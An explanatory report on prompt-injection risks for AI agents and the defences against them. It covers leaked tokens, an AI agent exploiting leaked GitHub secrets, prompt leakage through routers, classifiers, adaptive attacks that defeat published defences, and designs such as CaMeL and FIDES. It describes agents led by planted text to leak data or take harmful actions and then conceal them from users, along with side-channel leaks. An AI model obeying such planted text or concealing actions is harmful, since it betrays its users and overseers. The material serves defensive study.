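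Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use. Access tokens that expired within an hour would have been useless by August, but the attackers had also taken refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. A short lifetime helps only if the refresh token expires too, or works only with a key that the thief doesn't have. Tokens with a narrow scope would also have limited the loss, because a chat agent that only needs to add new contacts doesn't need permission to export support cases.

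Salesforce's customers could have noticed the theft themselves, because the attackers deleted the export jobs but not the event logs. Google recommends checking those logs for unusual activity by the Drift account. The shop could similarly set up an alert for when the agent's service account, which normally reads one order at a time, requests thousands of orders.

### Secrets in code and sandboxes

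Leaving a token in deleted history, as happened at the first of Perplexity's two companies, is a common mistake. Git keeps every earlier version of a project, so a key removed from the current code can still be read in the history. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes how quickly an attacker can now exploit this kind of leak. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's leaked secret, and logged in to Microsoft's cloud as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from the victim's key store. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later it was using the right one.

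The security company GitGuardian tested the same type of agent on a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight, including a key that the developer had deleted in the next change. Some of the instructions asked only for a general security assessment and didn't mention credentials. The model refused to use what it found, so the test measures only its ability to find credentials.

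With five minutes between search and theft, a company can't rely on noticing the leak and reacting. It has to cancel a leaked key instead of just deleting it from the code. Keys that expire quickly are even safer, because an old key left in the project's history no longer works.

Secrets are hard to protect in a sandbox because agents run code there that they wrote after reading text from strangers. Salt Labs, a security research group, used an email to get its code to run in Manus, a general-purpose agent. In March 2026, a dispute arose over a token that someone had taken from Perplexity Computer's sandbox. How useful such a token is to a thief depends on what it gives access to, when it expires and whether it works from another computer.

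An operator can avoid most of the problem by keeping the key outside the sandbox. Code in the sandbox sends its request without a key to a proxy, which checks the destination and the type of request, adds the key and forwards it. Malicious code could still misuse the connection while the sandbox is running, within the limits the proxy enforces, but it couldn't steal the key. The cloud service account attached to the sandbox needs the same care, because code that can't find a key in a file may request one from the metadata service.

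### Copies of the model's input

The model provider receives the whole conversation, including order records, each time the agent calls the model. Some operators send the conversation through a router, often to get a lower price. A router is a service that forwards requests to many providers, and every company on the route can read the text.

Researchers at the security company Dragos, led by HD Moore, tested what happens to data sent to AI providers. Between July and November 2026, they sent nearly two million prompts containing unique web addresses and fake credentials. No legitimate system would use these, so any attempt to use them meant that somebody had seen the prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data from at least three providers was exposed. In the most serious case, thieves stole a couple of hundred fake Amazon keys, tested some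 within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. Real customers' prompts had passed through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those too.

Several resellers on a marketplace for AI models could read and keep customers' prompts without a break-in, through the marketplace's normal logging functions. Some prompts sent to American providers went on to Chinese AI organisations, and one planted link turned up in a company's internal chat in China. In some cases, providers did not appear to honour customers' privacy settings, including one meant to prevent them from storing any data.

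The couple of hundred stolen keys can't be divided by the two million prompts to get a leak rate, because the experiment detects a leak only when somebody tries a key or opens a link. It would miss a thief who only read customer records. The results are also weak evidence about any particular provider, since the exposure was uneven.

The shop can reduce the risk by sending its requests directly to one provider instead of through a chain of resellers. It can remove passwords and card numbers from the conversation before each request, and it has no reason to put its own keys there. Customers' addresses are harder to remove when the agent needs them to answer. Dragos also recommends testing a provider's privacy settings before relying on them. The shop could do this on a small scale by putting a few fake keys in its own prompts and setting an alert for any attempt to use them.

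## Training models and filters to resist planted instructions

If the support manager's agent had ignored the paragraph planted in the complaint email, it would have written its summary and the orders would have stayed in the database. Companies that build models try to train them to ignore planted instructions. Many operators also add a classifier, a separate program that examines incoming text or planned actions and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Both measures stop most planted instructions, but they do much worse when the attacker knows the defence and can keep trying.

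### Training a model to rank its instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above tool results. In 2024, OpenAI researchers published a method for training models to follow this ranking. The developer takes an ordinary task, such as summarising an email, inserts an unrelated instruction into the email, and trains the model to give the summary it would have written without the insertion. In other examples, the lower-ranked instruction doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked one, such as a customer's request for a reply in Spanish, and the model is trained to follow it. Without these examples, the model might learn to ignore its users.

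StruQ, also from 2024, separates instructions from data. The application sends the model two parts divided by reserved markers, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an outsider can't fake a boundary. The model is trained on examples with planted instructions in the data part, where the correct answer responds only to the instruction part. SecAlign, a later method from the same group, trains on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the planted instructions. Training makes the first more probable relative to the second. Meta SecAlign applies the method to a large open model.

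This still protects less well than a parameterised query, because the model reads both parts as one sequence and only its training makes it treat them differently. Ye and colleagues' experiment with role labels suggests how that training can fail.

A strict ranking can also stop an agent from doing what its user wants. If the manager tells her agent to do whatever Ben asks in his email, the agent has to follow instructions in the data it reads.

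### What a filter can see

A filter can sit at several points in the agent loop, and its position determines what it has to go on.

| Position | What it examines | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The email, page or tool result | PromptGuard, PIGuard | Text that reads like an ordinary request |
| Before the model, with a test | A detector model's response to the text | DataSentinel | Text that redefines the task without spoiling the test |
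| Before a tool runs | The tool calls the model proposes | MELON | Instructions that take effect only during the real task |
| After the model | The reply | A check for private data | Data in an altered form, or data that leaves through a tool |

PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models that developers have trained further on harmless prompts and known attacks. These filters judge a passage largely by its wording, so a note saying that company policy requires one extra step looks the same whether a colleague or an attacker wrote it.

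DataSentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret code while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the code, the text has probably changed the model's behaviour, so DataSentinel rejects the text. MELON runs the agent twice, once on the user's request and once on a harmless request to summarise the same tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the tool results, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

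Because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can flag more honest emails than malicious ones. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a month, five of them with planted instructions, and a filter catches all five but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would have to look through about 100 honest emails to find the five. An operator who loosens the filter to avoid this work lets more attacks through.

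Microsoft combines hardened system prompts, a technique called spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart, and a detection product called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Anthropic has measured how much protection its safeguards add for browser agents. Its automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The rates are shares of all the attacks each model encountered.

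| Model | Model alone | With the earlier safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier safeguards achieved little, but the improved ones cut successful attacks by more than four-fifths. This is good evidence that a filter can help, though Anthropic built both the safeguards and the attacker.

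### Attacks tuned to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break 12 published defences. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two mainly target jailbreaks. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objected that most developers had tested these defences against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence.

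Nasr and colleagues instead used a program that repeatedly proposes several attack texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In one version a language model rewrites the candidates, and in another, reinforcement learning also improves the model that writes them. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

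| Defence | Type | Result of the tuned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Extra markers or a repeated user request in the prompt | Over 95% success |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% success |
| Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Over 90% success |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% success |
| DataSentinel | Secret test | Bypassed in every case |
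| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's stock attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the two prompt-based defences and 2 per cent against Meta SecAlign. Testing with a fixed list of attacks mostly measures whether a defence can recognise those attacks. Most of the successful attacks against the trained models imitated system-level text. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers were not obviously harmful, so a stricter setting would have blocked more legitimate messages. Stacking several classifiers did not solve the problem.

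These percentages are for an attacker with a large budget, and Nasr and colleagues did not measure how much effort it takes to break each defence. Their program also received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing the shop would never see. The human contest is harder to discount because participants had only limited feedback and still produced 123 successful injections against the strictest classifier setting. On a subset of scenarios and defences, people collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

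Earlier research on image recognition found that training against a fixed set of attacks quickly failed, and that models gained meaningful resistance only when new attacks were optimised during training. OpenAI now does something similar. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an internal model that learns to attack while a group of other models learns to resist it. GPT-Red receives a reward for each valid failure it causes. The defenders receive a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't earn it by refusing everything.

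In one trial, GPT-Red practised in simulation and then attacked an AI-run vending machine built by Andon Labs. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new $100 item for the same price and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed a test of direct injection one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 had four months earlier.

### The spring 2025 competition

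The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. An automated judge assessed each attempt, and human experts reviewed appeals.

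In one deployment, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its system prompt prohibited it from looking up anyone except the current user, and participants had to obtain another patient's records. The shop made the same mistake with order lookup, where other customers' data is protected only if the model follows its instructions.

| Policy violation | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
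|---|---|---|
| Leaking private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting goals that conflict with the rules | 7.0% | – |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text was almost five times as effective as a message typed by the user. Every model repeatedly committed every type of rule violation that the participants targeted. The 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts give a success rate of 3.4 per cent. The table's rates are higher, probably because they are measured per session and a session can contain several attempts.

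Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attack caused a violation in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten attacks caused violations in nearly all the scenarios. An attacker who starts with texts that have already worked is therefore far more dangerous than the average contestant.

### The indirect-injection competition

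The second study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers only indirect injection. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 use agents that call tools, 15 use coding agents and eight use agents that operate a graphical interface. Each scenario gave the attacker control of one piece of outside text, such as an email or a product review. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and then replied to the user without revealing it. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

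A program checked for the harmful action. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the reply had to score above 7 on all of them. Some scenarios used only one of the two checks. The organisers hid the models' names. They also asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the results describe the models alone.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8 against Kimi K2 and 8.5 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.8 per cent), followed by computer-use agents (3.1) and coding agents (2.5). Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

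Capability explained little of the difference between models. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks on it was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The developer's training methods seem to matter more. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini.

The fall from 27.1 per cent in the first competition to 3.2 per cent in the second does not measure progress, because the second used newer models, generally required concealment and counted every attempt. Its rates also don't predict what would happen in real deployments, because participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that an outsider writing to the shop would not have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks with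 a single planted text, though a contestant's average attempt is a poor guide to their best one.

### Whether attacks carry over between models

Dziemian and colleagues compiled a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on every model that could process them. The success rate was 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL, 51 per cent on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 per cent on Opus 4.5. It was 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, a large improvement on its predecessor.

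Attacks carried over mainly from strong models to weak ones. The 44 benchmark attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of those taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 2025 study found the same pattern, and found that models from one company tended to share weaknesses. Andy Zou, who worked on both studies, puts the overall transfer rate at 15 to 50 per cent (Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*). An attacker who beats the strongest model can therefore probably attack many other companies' agents too, though practising on a weak model teaches little about how to beat the strongest.

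Some attack texts also worked across tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The benchmark also includes 217 attacks that beat Meta's SecAlign model. Because it allows at most nine per scenario, these must come from at least 25 scenarios. Training on separate channels evidently did not prepare the model for people who could experiment freely.

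### The companies' own figures

Anthropic published attack success rates on a Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark, broken down by number of attempts, alongside Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the rates for one attempt as 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
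|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5 here, even though it was trained against GPT-Red and made a sixfold gain on OpenAI's test of direct injection, so resistance to one kind of attack does not necessarily carry over to another.

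Anthropic's lead also warrants some caution. After the indirect-injection contest, Gray Swan gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models and on open models, to help the company improve its models. A company that trains on these attacks could do better on a related benchmark than against a new attacker. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the indirect-injection benchmark.

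Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which covers tests in Anthropic's own software. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero failures in 129 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, because

(1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05

The Decoder adds that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

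OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.963 for robustness to known attacks on connected services, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. Because the test used known attacks, the score is weak evidence of how the model would resist an attacker who adapts. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections but failed 8.5 per cent of indirect tests, against 4.8 per cent for Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure matches neither of the rates for that model in Anthropic's comparison, so the tests must differ. Without knowing the number of attempts, we can't tell whether 8.5 per cent indicates a fairly resistant model or a weak one.

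In VentureBeat's comparison of the three companies' earlier models, Google disclosed the least. It gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3, while Anthropic published attack success rates for Opus 4.6 by type of agent and for up to 200 attempts. The best public figure for Google is therefore still Gray Swan's 16 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models.

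### One hundred attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^100). The chance passes 50 per cent at 139 attempts.

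Published results can be used to check the assumption that repeated attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for very strong attacks of 4.7 per cent after 1 attempt, 33.6 per cent after 10 and 63 per cent after 100. For Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports 17.8 per cent after 1 attempt and 78.6 per cent after 200.

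| Model | Rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than they would be if attempts were independent. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts mostly succeed on the same easy ones. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune and each attempt on the other half succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 0.5 per cent. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but on a randomly chosen task the chance is only 32 per cent.

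An attacker who learns from failures has a higher chance of succeeding. If the chance per attempt starts at 0.5 per cent and rises to 2 per cent after the first 50, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 72 per cent. In the indirect-injection contest, successes against several models came faster for a while, possibly because participants had found a method they could reuse. An attack that has worked once is also much more likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, whereas the average attempt on Opus 4.5 had succeeded one time in 200.

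### A low rate across millions of users

Suppose an email assistant serves ten million people, and one in a thousand receives an email containing planted instructions each month. An attack success rate of 8.5 per cent would affect 850 users a month, and a rate of 0.2 per cent would affect 20. Even with the lower rate, the operator should still expect victims every month.

The average success rate across all attempts would not predict the number of users affected if one attacker found a text that works and then used it in all 10,000 emails. If that text succeeded half the time, as the reruns suggest it might in an identical setting, 5,000 users would be affected. Real mailboxes differ, so the true number would probably be lower.

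At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, finding such a text takes 200 attempts on average, and the attacker can make them on their own account without alerting any victim. The operator of a hosted assistant may still notice, since all the attempts pass through its servers, and can look for linked accounts as Perplexity did. An operator that builds its agent on an open model loses much of this advantage, because the attacker can download the same model and test texts on it privately.

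The damage from a successful attack also depends on how much data the agent can reach. If the support manager's agent can open 4,000 orders and obeys 0.2 per cent of planted emails, each planted email exposes eight orders on average. An agent limited to Ana's two orders would expose an average of 0.17 orders per email, even if it obeyed 8.5 per cent of planted emails.

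## System designs that limit a deceived model

Even if planted instructions sometimes succeed, the shop can limit in advance what a deceived agent can do. David C argues that developers should assume some will succeed, because he doubts that anyone will ever cure prompt injection the way parameterised queries cured SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, by changing how it uses its permissions, but a model that reads strangers' text remains open to confusion. Designers should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and limit that with safeguards that don't depend on a model. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests not using a language model for the job.

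### Taking tools away

David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, once the support manager's agent has read an outsider's email, it could do only what the outsider could do.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a result close to this rule and checks the proof by computer. The proof assumes that the attacker can choose which text the model obeys and when. It compares the deceived agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys planted text. The real agent counts as secure if anything an attacker can learn from it could also be extracted from the imaginary one with some input. A calendar assistant that sends the user's free times to anyone who requests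 a meeting can pass this test, since the attacker could have requested one. The assistant fails if an injection also makes it send a password reset code.

Dongol shows that an agent passes if the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text. The tools have to be gone by the time the agent reads the text. If an agent reads an email, opens a customer's record and only then loses its email tool, text planted in the email can make it send the record first. If it loses the tool after reading the email but before opening the record, the planted text can still make it send anything already in its memory.

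The theorem covers injections that each cause a single call. It doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them, such as an attacker's search engine. It also doesn't address whether the agent remains useful. For example, an agent that loses its email tool when it reads an email can't answer that email.

### Fixing the plan first

In plan-then-execute designs, the model can still use tools, but it chooses how to use them before it reads any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The model first writes a plan with two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. The software then runs only those calls. A planted calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but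 it can change what the email says.

The manager's request for a summary of complaints suits this design well. The plan needs one call to read the mailbox, so a paragraph in an email asking the agent to forward order records can't change which tools run, but it could still make the summary false.

Planning first doesn't protect against an attacker who makes the request. For customer service, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an agent that only translates each message into one of a few fixed actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order, and never reads the result. Another option is to delete the customer's message from the model's input once the agent has turned it into a database query. If a customer asks for a quote on a car and slips in an instruction to offer a large discount, the model would then write its reply without that instruction in its input.

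### A privileged and a quarantined model

A plan often needs a model to read untrusted text, for example to find an order number in a complaint. The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, gives this job to a quarantined model that has no tools. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as ORDER_NUMBER, and the privileged model can pass this name to a tool without seeing the contents. The software fills in the real value when the tool runs.

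Planted text can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer. The privileged model may then send that answer somewhere or use it to choose a record, while following a plan that looks normal.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, adds protection against this. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a Python program (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). An interpreter runs the program and attaches metadata, called capabilities, to each value. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the metadata against a security policy, which might forbid emailing private data to someone who has no right to read it.

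### A planted order number

Suppose the manager asks her agent to answer Carla's email about a late parcel. Carla placed order 5004, but her email contains planted text telling any AI system to use order 5002, which belongs to Ben, and quote the delivery address. The privileged model wrote its five-step plan before anything opened the email.

| Step | What the plan does | Result | Who may read the result |
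|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads Carla's email | Her complaint and the planted text | Carla and staff |
| 2 | Asks the quarantined model for the order number | 5002 | Carla and staff |
| 3 | Looks up that order | Ben's order, including his address | Staff |
| 4 | Asks the quarantined model to write a reply | A reply containing Ben's address | Staff |
| 5 | Sends the reply to Carla | The software refuses the call | – |

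Ben and the staff may read Ben's order. The software obtained it using a number from Carla's email, which Carla and the staff may read. Whatever comes from both sources is open only to people who may read both:

{Carla, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}

Carla isn't in the resulting set, so the policy blocks the email. If the quarantined model had returned 5004, Carla would still have been allowed to read every value, and the system would have sent the reply.

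Fixing the plan in advance would not have stopped this attack, because emailing Carla was part of the plan. The row-level rule would not have stopped it either, because the lookup ran with the manager's permissions. The policy works even if the planted text goes undetected, but it depends on correct labels. If the shop had marked all orders as readable by any customer, the policy would have let Ben's address out.

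### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, uses similar labels but lets the model choose each step as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system labels each piece of data for integrity (whether it comes from a trusted source) and confidentiality (who may read it). It also gives the conversation a label matching the least trusted and most confidential data in it.

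When a tool returns data that would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES hides the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about its contents. If the model reads the contents itself, the whole conversation takes on the data's label, which limits what the agent can do afterwards.

Two policies use these labels. A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments come from trusted data. A call that sends information may run only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Operators can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for an email but accepting an untrusted body.

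Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. For example, it must determine whether an email asks for a meeting before deciding whether to create a calendar event. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so the answer cannot carry planted instructions and reveals at most one bit. The shop could similarly have its quarantined model classify each complaint as late, damaged or other. An attacker could still cause the wrong response, but only from among three prepared ones.

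### What AgentDojo measures

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file. Each environment also has attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and the benchmark pairs every user task with every goal in the same environment. The bank's 16 tasks and nine goals produce 144 of the original 629 security cases. A later version has 949 cases.

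AgentDojo measures how often agents complete tasks without an attack, how often they complete them correctly under attack, and how often attacks succeed. It checks outcomes with ordinary code, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model used as a judge. In 2024, no model completed more than 66 per cent of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks against the best agents succeeded less than 25 per cent of the time.

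Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent loop, both running GPT-4o. They counted successful attacks, correcting the benchmark's scoring by hand where it was wrong, and measured task completion without attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
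| FIDES without policies | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policies stopped every attack, whichever agent they controlled. The main benefit of FIDES is that it completes more tasks under these policies. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50 per cent of the tasks with policies, while the ordinary agent completed 42 per cent with policies and 84 per cent without them. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so the labels relied on knowledge of the attacks that an operator wouldn't have.

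*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models and compared it with the paper's own agent, Randori. Randori develops a program on simulated data, then runs it on the real data once it works. Its plan can declare in advance that a particular piece of untrusted data is acceptable for a particular purpose. For example, it can allow the amount in a bill to be used when the user has asked Randori to pay that bill.

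| System | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

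CaMeL's policies stopped five attacks but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. The benchmark probably understates the policies' benefit. In two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning first is enough to stop it. Carla's attack needs no such call, and an attacker who knew the design would choose an attack like hers. Small differences in the table also mean little, because it covers only 16 different tasks.

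Newer benchmarks test conditions that AgentDojo leaves out. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores all such instructions will fail those tasks.

### What still gets through

Randori's two failures were both on the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No label can separate a false bill from a real one when the user has told the agent to trust the file. Labels also don't stop planted text from distorting an answer. In Carla's case, a reply containing only her own order's details could still falsely promise her a refund, and a planted email could make the manager's summary leave out a complaint.

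An agent's choice of next step can also leak data. Suppose the plan sends Carla one of two fixed replies, depending on whether the quarantined model says her parcel is late. Neither reply contains private data, so both pass a check on their contents. But planted text could make the quarantined model base its answer on one bit of Ben's phone number. Each email would then reveal one bit, and a ten-digit number contains just over 33 bits, so 34 emails would be enough. Dongol proves that a design with labels like those in CaMeL's normal mode has this kind of leak. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which labels values according to the conditions that led to them.

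Garby and colleagues found two ways to get around CaMeL's tracking of conditions that depend on secret data. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program runs a line that changes the variable. If a program skips that line exactly when a bank balance is high, the unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high but still counts as public. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside its tracking. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can disclose the secret one bit at a time. These leaks don't make CaMeL's ordinary checks useless, but they show why the researchers wanted a machine-checked proof for the software that runs the agent.

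Costa and colleagues deliberately left leaks through the order of tool calls outside FIDES's guarantee. They argue that preventing all such leaks would amount to banning any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret. The guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies for covering only one moment at a time. A shop might want a rule about a sequence of events, such as requiring a customer to return a parcel before getting a refund. Good policies are also hard to write. Suresh and Gao's automatic check of AgentCap's customer-service policy found that no agent could ever use the tool for deleting a customer, because two of the rules contradicted each other. That mistake was harmless, but one that granted too much access could let an agent do damage.

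### Several agents and graphical interfaces

A guarantee for one agent can fail when the agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent treated the instruction as data, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

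Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On MultiAgentDojo, their extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The standard attacks evidently seldom exploit the gap between agents, but an attacker who knew about it would. The researchers ran CaMeL without security policies in these tests, so the figures measure only protection against unplanned tool calls.

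Agents that click through websites are harder to protect, because they usually need to see each screen before choosing the next action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for different screens. Larger commercial models kept up to 57 per cent of their performance under this design. A hostile page could still steer the agent into a branch that suited the attacker, for example through a cookie notice.

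### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for developers who can't build such a system. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

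An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to cover changes as well as outgoing data, so it also applies when planted text could cause an agent to delete orders.

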